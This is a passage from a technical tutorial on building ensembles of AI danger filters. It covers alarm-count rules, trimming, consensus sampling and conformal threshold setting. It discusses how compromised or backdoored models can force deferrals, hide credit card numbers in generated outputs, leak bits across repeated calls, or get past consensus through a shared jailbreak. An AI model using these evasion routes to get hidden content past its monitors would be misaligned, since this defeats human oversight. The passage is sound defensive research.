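The r-th highest score exceeds the threshold exactly when at least r members' scores do, so comparing it with the threshold is the same as counting alarms. With r = 1, any member can cause a deferral, and with five members and r = 3, it takes a majority.

This makes it possible to work out which values of r are safe when some members are *compromised*, meaning that their scores may be arbitrary because of a fault, poisoning or an attack. Suppose there are a compromised members. On a particular dangerous request, h honest members recognise the danger and score above the threshold. At worst, every compromised member reports 0, so the system counts only h alarms. It is certain to defer only if

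r ≤ h.

On a harmless request that no honest member flags, the worst case is that every compromised member reports 1. The system then counts a alarms, and avoids a forced deferral only if

r > a.

Both conditions hold when a < r ≤ h, and such an r exists only if h > a. So the honest members that recognise the danger must outnumber the compromised ones. An honest majority is not enough, because honest members that miss the danger don't help.

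With five members, one of them compromised, r = 2 works if at least two of the four honest members recognise the danger. With two compromised, r has to be 3, and all three honest members must recognise the danger. With three compromised, no value of r works. False alarms from honest members further narrow the range of values that work. If one honest member wrongly flags the harmless request and one member is compromised, r has to be at least 3 to prevent the deferral.

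Under the maximum, a compromised member that reports 1 for every request would send all 10,000 requests a day to people who can read only 200. If r, the number of members that must raise an alarm, is raised to 2, a request is sent only when another member raises an alarm too. But no choice of r helps with a danger that every honest member misses.

Counting alarms against a common threshold also requires members to use the scale in the same way. In the medical panel, the strictest model's average score was 0.158 and the most lenient model's was 0.072. One model used only seven different values. With a common threshold, the strictest model would raise far more alarms than the others, so each member should keep its own threshold, which the builders set when selecting the members.

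*Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts* (Guo and Kong, 2024) gives a theoretical argument for ignoring lone alarms. Each expert reports "high" or "low", and up to k of them are adversaries who know the truth, see the honest reports and coordinate their own. Guo and Kong look for the rule whose worst-case error is closest to that of an ideal observer who knows which experts are honest and how their reports relate to the truth. When the error is the absolute distance between the pooled score and the truth, they prove that the best rule drops the k highest and k lowest reports and averages the rest. With five members and k = 1, a lone alarm could have come from the adversary, so the pooled score is 0, the same as with no alarms. The score is 1/3 for two alarms, 2/3 for three and 1 for four or five.

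The proof depends on assumptions that don't fit a danger filter well. It assumes that a missed danger is as bad as a false alarm, that the honest experts are equally accurate, and that the share of adversaries is below a certain limit. It also assumes that a single honest alarm makes danger more likely than not, which is rarely true when danger is rare. In the running example, only 4.3% of even the requests that the whole system deferred were dangerous. Guo and Kong's rules did better than averaging in a test with several image classifiers, but Guo and Kong also show that a small group of adversaries can do a lot of damage in more general settings.

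### Choosing r when a miss costs more than a review

When no member is compromised, the choice of r depends on how much extra human review the builders will accept for each additional danger caught. The table uses invented figures for a day with 10 dangerous and 9,990 harmless requests. The members' errors overlap, so even r = 1 misses some dangers.

| Alarms needed (r) | Dangers caught per day | Harmless requests deferred | Extra reviews per additional danger caught |
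|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.5 | 5 | 2 |
| 4 | 8.0 | 20 | 11 |
| 3 | 8.7 | 60 | 58 |
| 2 | 9.2 | 150 | 181 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 450 | 751 |

If missing a danger is ten times as bad as doing a review, the best choice is r = 5, since going down to r = 4 adds 11 reviews for each additional danger caught. If it is 200 times as bad, the best choice is r = 2. Only a ratio above 751 justifies r = 1, but that setting would require about 460 reviews a day, and the reviewers can do only 200. The builders therefore need to know how much worse a miss is than a review, and they need a table like this one from their own labelled data.

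The rule can also make the required number of alarms depend on how high the scores are. For example, the system could defer if two members score above 0.10 or if one scores above 0.90. This catches request A without deferring every request that one member scores as slightly suspicious, but it again lets a single compromised member force deferrals. A daily limit of, say, 20 deferrals triggered by each member alone would restrict how many such requests that member could add to the queue, although an attacker who knew about the limit could try to use it up before sending the dangerous request.

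None of these alarm rules produces a probability. The highest of five calibrated scores tends to be too high, and the lowest tends to be too low. The threshold of 0.10 came from comparing a probability with costs, so it doesn't apply directly to these rules. The builders have to use labelled examples to set a new threshold for whichever rule they choose.

### Trimming to correct confidence

Trimming can also correct a group's confidence, a use people sometimes confuse with protection against bad members. Jose, Grushka-Cockayne and Lichtendahl (2014) recommend it for this purpose in *Trimmed Opinion Pools and the Crowd's Calibration Problem*. Each forecast they combine is a whole probability distribution, such as how likely each rate of inflation is. If the forecasters' distributions centre on very different rates, their average is very wide, and the group looks less certain than it should.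 Exterior trimming removes the outermost forecasts, which makes the average narrower.

When the forecasters are overconfident and similar to one another, their average is instead too narrow. Interior trimming widens it by removing the moderate forecasts. Jose and colleagues tested both methods on surveys of professional forecasters in the US and Europe and found that trimmed pools can beat the plain average.

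Interior trimming was designed to improve calibration, but it makes a system easier to manipulate. If it drops the three middle scores for request A, only 0.02 and 0.95 remain, so the pooled score is 0.485 and the outlying member's share of the result rises from a fifth to a half. Interior trimming is meant for groups of similar, overconfident forecasters, and an ensemble of language models trained on much the same text may well be such a group. For that ensemble, the trimming that might improve calibration would also weaken protection against a faulty member. Builders can avoid this conflict by pooling with a robust rule and then using labelled examples to correct the confidence of the result.

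Later studies have not found one type of trimming that works best everywhere. Taylor and Taylor (2020), in *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality*, combined forecasts from up to 36 teams for the whole US, each state and the District of Columbia. The mean did well where deaths were high, while the median and some kinds of trimming did better where deaths were low or moderate. They also summarise three earlier comparisons. One favoured dropping both extremes, another found that exterior trimming worked very well on some of its data, and the third, which used 100,000 data series, favoured the median and interior trimming.

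*Forecast combinations* (Wang, Hyndman and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, reports little consensus on whether to combine forecasts with the mean or the median. It cites evidence that trimmed means are attractive when the individual forecasts vary widely. It also finds that simple averages are hard to beat, because more elaborate rules must estimate weights from limited data.

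*Combining a Large Pool of Forecasts of Value-at-Risk and Expected Shortfall* (Taylor and Wang, 2025) comes closer to the problem of a danger filter, because it concerns rare financial losses that are costly to underestimate. It combines up to 90 methods for forecasting extreme daily losses on six stock markets. Each method predicted the loss that should be exceeded on only 2.5% of days, and the average loss on those days. One combining rule trimmed only the forecasts that predicted the mildest losses. The table gives the average percentage improvement over a simple benchmark, for methods and rules fitted on either 1,800 or 900 days of data.

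| Rule | 90 methods, 1,800 days | 6 methods, 1,800 days | 90 methods, 900 days | 6 methods, 900 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 14.1 | 13.6 | 15.0 | 15.2 |
| Drop both extremes | 14.0 | 13.8 | 15.1 | 15.8 |
| Drop the mildest forecasts | 14.3 | 14.1 | 15.1 | 15.3 |
| Weight by past accuracy | 14.5 | 14.9 | 15.7 | 17.3 |

One-sided trimming was among the best rules in the main test with 90 methods, because the forecasts as a group underestimated the risk. But its lead over the mean was small and nearly disappeared with the shorter fitting period. A more flexible rule that could trim a different amount from each side usually did worse, even though it included one-sided trimming as a special case. With six methods, about the size of the ensemble in the running example, weighting by past accuracy gave the largest gains. That weighting requires a record of outcomes, which is available daily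 for stock markets but not for a danger filter.

In a danger filter, one-sided trimming means dropping the lowest scores. If the rule drops the two lowest, request A gets 0.35 and request B gets 0.40, so the system defers both. This protects against members that wrongly give low scores, which makes sense when misses do serious harm. It protects less against forced deferrals than the mean, since a single score of 1 now adds 0.33 instead of 0.20. Trimming also raises the scores of harmless requests, so it needs a new threshold. It helps only if it separates dangerous requests from harmless ones better at the same deferral rate.

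### When weak warnings should add up

All six rules share a limitation even when no model is faulty or under attack. Satopää illustrates it with two doctors who examine the same patient. One sees only an MRI scan and the other only a blood test, and each puts the probability that the patient is healthy at 0.9. Anyone who saw both results would be more confident, but any average of the two probabilities is still 0.9.

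The effect can be large when danger is rare. Suppose one in 1,000 requests is dangerous. One member reads only the message, another reads only the account's history, and each gives a probability of 0.05. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of danger by about 53. If the two are independent given whether the request is dangerous, together they multiply the odds by 53 twice, which gives a probability of 0.73. The mean, median and maximum are all still 0.05, so the system answers the request instead of handing it to a human.

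Satopää proves a general version of this. If calibrated forecasters have finite information and sometimes disagree, a rule whose result always falls strictly between their lowest and highest forecasts cannot use all the information in those forecasts. This result applies to the mean, the trimmed mean and the logarithmic pool, and in most realistic cases to the median.

This matters less when the members share more of their information. When 787 people guessed the weight of an ox in 1906, their average was 1,197 pounds and the true weight was 1,198. They had all looked at the same ox, so averaging lost little private information. Forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, who predicted world events, knew different things. Their average probabilities were too cautious, and moving those averages away from 0.5 made them more accurate.

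A danger filter should move scores away from the base rate instead. A score of 0.05 is below 0.5, so moving it away from 0.5 would make it lower, although it is 50 times the base rate and therefore a warning. The builders can fit the right adjustment with a logistic regression:

log-odds of danger = a + b × (average log-odds of the members).

For the two members with independent evidence, b is 2 and a is 6.9, which turns 0.05 into 0.73. If both had read the same message and drawn the same conclusions from it, b would be 1 and a would be 0, and 0.05 would stay 0.05. Five similar models that read the same text are probably much closer to this second case. Treating them as independent would count the same evidence five times and produce extreme scores, both high and low. The adjustment is most useful for ensembles whose members see different evidence, and the fitted value of b indicates whether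 they do.

### More than two classes

Some filters sort requests into several classes, such as harmless, violent and self-harm, and each member gives a probability for each class. Taking the median separately for each class can fail badly. If three members are each certain of a different class, every class gets scores of 1, 0 and 0, so all three medians are 0, which would mean the request belongs to no class.

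The *geometric median* avoids this by treating each member's probabilities as a single point and finding the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. In the example, it gives each class a probability of 1/3. Its breakdown point is about one half, like the ordinary median's, and the builders don't have to guess how many members are bad, as they do with trimming.

Acharya and colleagues chose the geometric median because it can also detect unusual combinations of numbers that each look normal alone. When they replaced 30% of the scores with random extremes on several rating scales at once, its error was 1.18 points, compared with about 1.45 for the mean. When each member produces a single danger score, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so it also discards a lone warning. Related median rules exist for the output distributions of generative models and, under the name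 CrossMax, for image classifiers under attack.

The logarithmic pool has a different problem with several classes: its result depends on how finely the builders divide them. In an example from Elkin and Pettigrew, two forecasters both give a 50% chance of no rain but disagree about whether any rain would be heavy or light. If the classes are "rain" and "no rain", the pooled chance of no rain is 50%. Splitting "rain" into heavy and light raises that chance to about 51%, although both forecasters still say 50%. In a danger filter, splitting "dangerous" into types on which the members disagree would lower the pooled probability of danger. The builders can prevent this by adding up each member's probabilities for the dangerous classes before pooling.

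## Abstaining when generative models do not overlap

The pooling rules so far combine scores for a request. When the system also writes a response, that response may contain a danger that a reviewer can't see. A compromised model could hide a credit card number in the fine detail of an ordinary-looking picture, or a vulnerability in a long program. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, cite proofs that some hidden messages can't be detected by any practical inspection of the output alone. Their method, *consensus sampling*, compares the probabilities that several models assign to the whole output. A model that hides a message in a picture assigns that picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model would.

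The method needs to sample outputs from each model and calculate each model's probability of producing any given output. For a language model, this probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in the text.

The idea comes from *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, in which Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023) train two models on separate halves of the data, with each protected work in only one half. For each possible output, they take the lower of the two models' probabilities, then rescale these to add up to 1. Suppose each model has memorised a different work and reproduces it half the time, and the models are otherwise identical. Each work has a probability of 0.5 under one model and almost 0 under the other, so the combined model almost never reproduces either.

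### The median distribution

With three or more models, the median can replace the minimum. Suppose three models answer the same request, and the only possible outputs are two safe answers, A and B, and an unsafe one, U.

| | A | B | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest model 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Honest model 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Compromised model | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Average of all three | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
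| Median | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average of the two lowest | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0 |

A system that picks a model at random and uses its output returns U 30% of the time. The medians add up to 0.9. Dividing each by 0.9 gives the *median distribution*, which returns A 56% of the time and B 44% of the time, and never returns U.

The *overlap* of the honest models is the probability they share. It is the sum of the lowest probabilities that any honest model gives each output, which here is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe, the median distribution's risk of an unsafe output is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap.

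Real models have too many possible outputs to list, and no one knows an efficient way to sample from the median distribution without listing them. The bound also depends on the overlap of the safe models, which the builders can't calculate without knowing which models are safe.

### The algorithm

Consensus sampling avoids both problems. The builders choose s, the number of models they assume to be safe out of k, and R, the maximum number of attempts. For each request, the system then does the following:

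1. Pick one of the k models at random and sample an output from it.
2. Calculate the probability that each of the k models gives to that output.
3. Return the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest of these figures divided by the average of all k.
4. If it does not return the output, try again, and abstain after R failures.

In the example, k = 3, and the builders set s = 2 and R = 3. The system accepts A with probability 0.3/0.4, or 75%, and B with probability 0.2/0.3, or 67%. It never accepts U, because two of the three models give U a probability of 0.

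One attempt returns A with probability 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.3 and B with probability 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2, so it succeeds half the time. All three attempts fail with probability 0.5³, or 12.5%. The system therefore returns A on 52.5% of requests, returns B on 35% and abstains on the other 12.5%.

In general, the probability of abstaining is

(1 − Z)^R,

where Z is the chance that one attempt succeeds. It equals the sum, over all outputs, of the average of the s lowest probabilities.

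### Why the guarantee holds

Kalai and colleagues prove that the risk of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models. The bound holds for any definition of "unsafe" and however the other models behave.

The proof is short. The chance that one attempt returns a particular output y is

(average of all k) × (average of the s lowest) / (average of all k) = average of the s lowest.

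The probability that one attempt outputs y can't exceed the average probability that any fixed group of s models gives to y, including the s safest. Summed over all unsafe outputs, this means one attempt is no more likely to produce an unsafe output than the s safest models are on average. With up to R attempts, the risk is at most R times that average.

If each honest model had a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe output, the limit with R = 3 would be three in a million. But the guarantee is only useful if s models are safe. If two of the three models were compromised and each gave U a probability of 0.9, the average risk of the two safest would be 45%. Three times that is more than 100%, so the limit would be meaningless.

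With s = 1, only one model has to be safe, but a single compromised model can force the system to abstain by giving ordinary outputs very low probabilities. In the example, s = 1 lowers Z from 0.5 to 0.1 and raises the abstention rate from 12.5% to 73%.

A larger R reduces abstention but raises the limit on risk. Kalai and colleagues prove that no other method with the same abstention rate has as good a worst-case guarantee.

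### When honest models share little

Now suppose the honest models prefer different safe answers. The first gives A a probability of 0.95 and B 0.05, the second does the reverse, and the compromised model stays the same. The honest models' overlap falls from 0.9 to 0.1, and Z also falls to 0.1. The system now abstains on 73% of requests, even though both honest models would always give a safe answer. Bringing the abstention rate back to about 12.5% takes 20 attempts, which raises the limit from 3 to 20 times the honest models' average risk.

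Language models are likely to overlap little on long texts. Vyas and colleagues trained two 350-million-parameter models on separate data, and their results imply an average overlap of roughly 85% per token. If these overlaps multiplied, the total would be 4% after 20 tokens and about one in seven million after 100. Multiplying underestimates the overlap, because one model's higher probability for one token can offset its lower probability for another. Kalai and colleagues also point out that a text which starts with one style of punctuation tends to keep it, so the models may differ on that choice only once. Even so, they call low overlap between honest language models a crucial limitation.

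To increase overlap, a small model that is unlikely to hide messages could write every answer, using short hints from the larger models. The builders could also multiply every acceptance probability by a fixed factor, capping the result at 1. A factor of 4 would reduce abstention in the low-overlap example from 73% to 22%, but would also quadruple the limit on risk.

Restricting the possible outputs also makes overlap more likely. Two agents choosing from the same ten permitted actions are more likely to match than two models each writing a page of text.

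### Experiments with hidden messages

Kalai and colleagues first tested the method on random strings of 64 bits. One safe source made every string equally likely, and another made each bit a 1 with probability 0.52. An unsafe source hid a secret of 1 to 16 bits in positions fixed by a key. Consensus sampling blocked longer secrets more effectively because the safe sources rarely produce them by chance, while a one-bit secret appears in half of all random strings. For a 16-bit secret and five attempts, the theorem limits the risk to about 0.01%. The two safe sources overlap by about 87%, so the formula gives an abstention rate of about 6%.

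Another experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates images as sequences of tokens. For each of 30 prompts, two sources produced ordinary images, and a third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its image. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 test images that contained one. Choosing a source at random would return an image with a hidden number a third of the time, but consensus sampling with s = 2 never did.

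| Attempts allowed (R) | Observed abstention | Abstention predicted by the formula | Images returned with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 50% | 0 of 30 |
| 2 | 23% | 25% | 0 of 30 |
| 3 | 10% | 12.5% | 0 of 30 |
| 4 | 0% | 6% | 0 of 30 |

The observed rates are consistent with the formula, allowing for the small sample of 30 prompts. But the test was easy. Both honest sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. The compromised source gave its own image a probability of 1 and all others 0, which made it very easy to identify. Kalai and colleagues describe the experiment as a sanity check rather than a test against strong attacks.

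### A harder test with language models

Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026), in *Defense via Consensus*, compared consensus sampling with their own method on text. They fine-tuned four copies of a 7-billion-parameter model to classify users' commands. The training data also taught one to three copies to give bad medical advice and the rest to give good advice.

With one copy assumed safe (s = 1) and up to 20 attempts, consensus sampling returned 321 to 326 of 360 command classifications, which are short and follow a fixed format, but only one or two of 80 medical answers. When only one copy was bad and the builders assumed that three were safe (s = 3), it returned 78 of the 80 medical answers, and one of those 78 was bad. The choice of s can therefore determine whether the method is usable, and the builders have to choose it without knowing how many models are safe.

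In another test, two models almost always began their responses with different words from each other, and consensus sampling abstained on all 64 requests. A difference that small can remove nearly all the overlap between two models, even when the rest of their answers would match.

Narang and colleagues' method compares the models at each token, so it can drop a disputed word without discarding the whole answer. One version keeps only the changes from the original model that all the fine-tuned copies share. It answered every medical question and gave bad advice on 3 or 4 of 80, compared with 17 to 34 of 80 for a single model trained on all the data. This version depends on the original model being a safe fallback. The effects of rescaling the probabilities at every token can also compound over a long answer, so the guarantee of at most R times the average risk no longer holds.

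### Limits of the guarantee

Consensus sampling needs each model's exact probability for text that another model wrote, and many commercial models don't provide this. For example, Narang and colleagues could get only the five most likely next tokens from GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and up to 20 from Kimi K2.6. They used questions about favourite animals to test a token-level rule that takes the lower of two models' probabilities. The rule abstained on 31% of the questions with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 22% with Kimi K2.6, because the two lists of tokens often had no tokens in common.

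The guarantee also does not protect against a prompt that misleads most of the models at once. If a jailbreak makes all three models give U a probability of 0.8 and they agree on the other outputs too, consensus sampling returns U 80% of the time and never abstains. As with the shared failures described earlier, the models agree because they share a weakness. Kalai and colleagues expect the method to work better against backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model. To defeat the method, the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models.

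Small leaks can add up over repeated calls. A compromised model can influence which of R candidate outputs the system returns, or make it abstain. That gives it R + 1 options, so one response can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits. With R = 3 this is 2 bits, so leaking the 67-bit credit card number would take at least 34 responses. An attacker who can send thousands of requests could therefore extract it unless the system limits the number of calls.

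### Sending abstentions to a reviewer

When consensus sampling abstains, the system can defer the request to a human. But if it abstained on 12.5% of 10,000 daily requests, humans would have to review 1,250 a day, and the reviewers in the running example can do only 200. If Z is 0.5 for every request, raising R from 3 to 6 would lower the number of reviews to 156 a day, but it would also double the limit on risk. Reviewers would then have time for only 44 more requests a day, including those with high danger scores.

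Most of these deferrals would probably be harmless, since honest models often word their answers differently. The builders should measure how often the method abstains on ordinary traffic before using it, and perhaps use it only for short or high-stakes outputs.

The reviewer shouldn't choose one of the rejected outputs, because people can't see a well-hidden message either. Writing a response or refusing the request is safer.

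### Returning an answer instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (Cui, Fu and colleagues, 2025) proposes *Reliable Consensus Sampling*, a version that never abstains. It makes the same R attempts but stores the rejected outputs. If every attempt fails, it takes the s stored outputs with the highest acceptance probabilities, or all R if R is smaller than s. For each of these outputs, it adds up the k − s highest probabilities the models gave that output, then returns the output with the largest total.

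The proof limits the risk to

R × (average risk of the s safest models) + (1 − Z)^R × ρ,

where ρ is the chance that this final step returns an unsafe output. The paper treats the second term as negligible because it shrinks exponentially as R grows. But if the models overlap little, R has to be very large for this to happen, and that increases the first term. In the low-overlap example with R = 3, (1 − Z)^R is 0.73, so the second term could be as high as 73%.

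Even with the original numbers, the final step often returns a bad output. It returns U whenever at least two of the three rejected outputs are U, because the compromised model's 0.9 is the highest probability any model gives to any output. This happens on 8.1% of requests, whereas ordinary consensus sampling never returns U. If the honest models overlap little and the compromised model always produces U, the rate rises to 24%.

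Cui and colleagues tested both methods on simulated probability distributions. When most models were safe, consensus sampling returned a response from a safe model in 20% of trials, and the new method, which does not abstain, did so in 83%. When compromised models colluded, the shares were 1% and 68%. Consensus sampling abstained in 72% of trials in the first case and 83% in the second, so it returned a response from a compromised model in about 8% and 16%. The new method did so in 17% and 32%, about twice as often.

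Cui and colleagues argue that abstaining is unacceptable for ordinary tasks such as mathematics, medical diagnosis and programming. This concern is reasonable when no one can take over. They describe a compromise in which, after R failures, the system flips a coin to decide whether to abstain or return an answer. In the original example, it would abstain on about 6% of requests and return U on about 4%.

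In the original example, 65% of the answers from the final step are unsafe, far above the earlier review threshold of 10%, so a system with a human reviewer should defer those requests instead of answering them. If the review queue is full, the system can refuse them.

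## Setting the threshold with a conformal guarantee

When the pooled score is not a true probability, the builders can set the threshold with a conformal method, which uses only the order of the scores. They choose what share of dangerous requests they are willing to miss, and the method calculates the threshold from a set of labelled examples.

### A threshold from ranks

The most common version, *split conformal* calibration, splits the labelled data in two. The builders use one part to design the system and keep the other, the calibration set, for setting the threshold. To keep the missed-danger rate at or below a limit α, they do the following:

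1. Fix the members and the pooling rule.
2. Collect n dangerous requests that played no part in step 1, and compute the pooled score of each.
3. Sort these scores from lowest to highest.
4. Calculate k = ⌊α(n + 1)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down, and set the threshold at the k-th smallest score.
5. Defer every request that scores at or above the threshold.

With 99 examples and a limit of 5%, k is 5. Suppose the six lowest scores are 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.09, 0.11 and 0.16. The threshold is then the fifth lowest, 0.11. The system would now defer the question about household cleaners, which had an average score of 0.12.

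The system is guaranteed to miss a new dangerous request with probability at most α. To prove this, suppose we add the new request's score to the 99 calibration scores and sort all 100. If the new request is exchangeable with the calibration examples and no two scores are equal, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places. The system misses the request only if its score is below the fifth smallest calibration score, which puts it in one of the lowest five places. This happens with probability 5/100, or 5%. In general the probability is k/(n + 1), which can't exceed α because k was rounded down. The guarantee still holds when scores are equal, because the system defers a request whose score equals the threshold.

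The proof doesn't require the scores to be good or the members to be independent, but bad scores lead to more false alarms. The builders can count the requests that would go to reviewers by applying the threshold to a day of unlabelled traffic. If 600 of the 10,000 requests score 0.11 or more and reviewers can read only 200, these members can't meet the 5% limit with the current reviewers. The builders then need better members, more reviewers or a higher limit.

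A low limit also requires many examples. If α(n + 1) is less than 1, k is 0, and the only safe choice is to defer everything. A limit of 5% therefore needs at least 19 dangerous examples, 1% needs 99, and 0.1% needs 999. At ten dangerous requests a day, collecting 999 takes 100 days, even if someone identifies every one.

Dangerous requests for calibration are hard to find because reviewers mostly see requests the system has already deferred. Those have high scores, so calibrating on them alone would set the threshold too high. A random sample of traffic avoids this bias, but it would take about 99,000 requests to find 99 dangerous ones. Builders may write or buy test requests instead, but the guarantee then applies to requests of that kind and can fail on live traffic that differs.

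### One calibration set can be unlucky

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the builders might have drawn, but they draw only one. If the lowest scores in that set are unusually high, the system will miss more than 5% of dangers for as long as it uses that threshold.

Angelopoulos and Bates give the exact distribution of the error rate for a fixed calibration set. In this example, the true missed-danger rate follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k. With 99 examples and k = 5, there is a 44% chance that the true rate is above 5% and a 9% chance that it is above 8%. With 999 examples and k = 50, the standard deviation of the true rate falls from 2.2 to 0.7 percentage points.

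Builders who want more confidence in their own threshold can set it at a lower score. With 99 examples, the second smallest score gives 96% confidence that the true rate is at most 5%. For a limit of 0.1%, the lowest of 999 scores gives only 63% confidence. Reaching 95% confidence takes 2,995 examples, or about 300 days of dangerous requests.

### Misses that an average can hide

Many conformal methods produce a *prediction set*, a list of labels that the method can't rule out. The usual guarantee is that the set contains the true label for, say, 95% of all inputs. This guarantee is of little use when dangerous requests are rare. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a system that always returns {harmless} includes the true label for 99.9% of requests but misses every dangerous one.

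Calibrating on each class separately prevents this. The steps above already do this for the class that matters most, because they use only dangerous examples. Builders can also use harmless examples to set a second, higher threshold for automatic refusal. With 9,999 harmless examples and a 0.1% limit on wrongful refusals, the system refuses requests that score above the tenth-highest example. On average, it wrongly refuses about ten harmless users a day. Requests between the two thresholds go to reviewers.

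The guarantee limits the average miss rate over all dangerous requests, so the system can meet it and still fail on an entire group. If 5% of dangerous requests are in regional slang, the system can miss all of them and still meet a 5% limit. The builders can calibrate separately for slang if the system can recognise it when a request arrives. Each group needs its own calibration set, with at least 19 dangerous examples for a 5% limit.

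Angelopoulos and Bates explain that no method can in general guarantee the same coverage for each individual input, and they recommend measuring coverage in each group and reporting the lowest. A 5% limit therefore does not mean that a particular dangerous request has a 95% chance of reaching a reviewer.

### Limiting other kinds of error

Builders may want to limit something other than the missed-danger rate. The main methods differ in what they limit. They also differ in whether the limit holds on average over calibration sets or with high probability for the one set the builders have.

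| Method | What it limits | When the limit holds |
|---|---|---|
| Split conformal, dangerous examples only | Missed-danger rate | On average |
| Conformal risk control | Average of a bounded loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious | On average |
| Learn-then-test | Almost any error rate, or several at once | With a chosen probability, such as 90% |
| Clopper–Pearson bound | Selective risk | With a chosen probability, after a correction for trying several thresholds |

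**Conformal risk control** allows some errors to count more than others. Suppose the builders rate the harm of missing each dangerous request from 0 to 1, with 1 for a poisoning and 0.05 for a rude message. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the least cautious threshold for which

(total loss on the n calibration examples + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α,

where B is the largest possible loss on one example. Adding B amounts to assuming that the new request will be as bad as possible. With 99 examples, B = 1 and α = 0.05, the total missed harm in the calibration set can be at most 4, which allows four poisonings or 80 rude messages. If every miss counts as 1, the system can miss four examples, so the threshold is the fifth smallest score, as before. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) confirms that the two methods are identical in this case.

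Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the method on images of polyps in the gut, with a limit of 10% on the share of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the share missed averaged 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. Many individual thresholds therefore went over the limit, which the guarantee allows because it covers only the average.

The method can fail if more caution sometimes increases the loss, as can happen with selective risk. If a system answers ten questions and gets one wrong, its selective risk is 10%. If it then declines one that it would have got right, the risk rises to about 11%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for such losses, the true average can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the proof actually depends on stability, which roughly means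 that adding or removing one example hardly changes the result. A loss that never rises with caution guarantees stability, but other losses can be stable enough too.

**Learn-then-test** (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) tests the hypothesis that a candidate threshold has an error rate above the limit. For each candidate, the builders calculate how likely the calibration results would be if the rate were exactly at the limit. If this probability, the p-value, is low enough, they accept the threshold.

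Testing many thresholds increases the risk of accepting a bad one by luck. One correction is to divide the permitted chance of failure, δ, by the number of thresholds. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids dividing δ by testing the most cautious threshold first and stopping at the first one that fails its test. The builders must choose the order without looking at the calibration data.

For example, suppose the limit is 5%, δ is 10%, and the calibration set has 99 dangerous requests. A threshold that misses none of them has a p-value of 0.6%, and one that misses a single request has a p-value of 3.9%, so both pass. A threshold that misses two has a p-value of 12.2%, so it fails and the test stops. The builders can use the threshold that misses a single request, which is the second smallest score from the earlier calculation.

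Learn-then-test can also handle several thresholds and limits at once. The rule that defers a request for either a high pooled score or high disagreement has two thresholds, and the builders can test them in pairs. They can require both a missed-danger rate below 5% and a false-alarm rate below 2% by using the larger of the two p-values. In one of the paper's tests on images, with two limits and δ set to 10%, the method, as designed, exceeded a limit in about 10% of the data splits.

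**The Clopper–Pearson bound** is the highest true error rate that is still plausible given the number of errors observed in a sample. If a system gets 5 of 200 answers wrong, its observed error rate is 2.5%, but the 95% bound is 5.2%. At any higher true rate, the chance of seeing five or fewer errors would be less than 5%. Hoeffding's simpler formula gives 11.2% for the same data, so the choice of bound can determine whether the system passes.

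To limit selective risk, the builders calculate this bound for the answers that each threshold would let through, then choose the threshold that lets through the most answers while keeping the bound below the limit. In *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, Dong and Shinnou (2026) prove that this works if the builders fix the list of thresholds in advance and divide δ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the bound in the example rises from 5.2% to 7.4%. However, the algorithm printed in the paper takes its thresholds from the calibration scores and doesn't divide δ, so builders who copy it don't get the guarantee.

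An older method, from *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), needs a smaller correction. It searches for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, so with 1,000 calibration examples it tests only ten thresholds and divides δ by 10 instead of 1,000.

A limit on selective risk is the wrong target for the danger filter because danger is so rare that a system that defers nothing would meet a 1% limit. These methods suit tasks where errors are common, such as answering questions or grading other models' work.

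### Pooling first or merging the verdicts

With five members, the builders can either pool the scores and calibrate once or calibrate each member separately and merge the results. The two methods give different guarantees.

If the builders pool the members' scores before setting the threshold, the pooled score can be treated like any single score, so the 5% limit holds however strongly the members' errors are correlated. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves this for any fixed way of combining scores, as long as the builders choose it without using the calibration set. Using the same 99 examples to choose the best of 252 ensembles and to set the threshold would break the guarantee.

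Calibrating each member separately gives each one its own threshold, and each misses at most 5% of dangers. A member raises an alarm when its prediction set includes "dangerous". If the system defers a request when most members raise an alarm, the guaranteed limit on missed dangers rises to 10%. Gasparin and Ramdas (2024) show in *Merging uncertainty sets via majority vote* that a majority vote of 95% sets guarantees only 90% coverage.

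The proof looks at the share of members that miss a dangerous request. Each member misses with probability at most α, so on average this share is at most α. The vote fails only when at least half the members miss. If that happens with probability q, the average share is at least q/2. Therefore q/2 ≤ α, and

q ≤ 2α.

With α = 5%, the vote can miss up to 10% of dangerous requests. For an odd number of members K, Gasparin and Ramdas give a slightly lower limit of 2αK/(K + 1), which is 8.3% for five members. The vote can reach this limit. If five members each miss 5 of 100 dangerous requests, they make 25 misses in total. If the misses always fall on three members at once, the vote fails on 25/3, or about 8.3, of the requests.

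The same argument gives a limit for any number of alarms:

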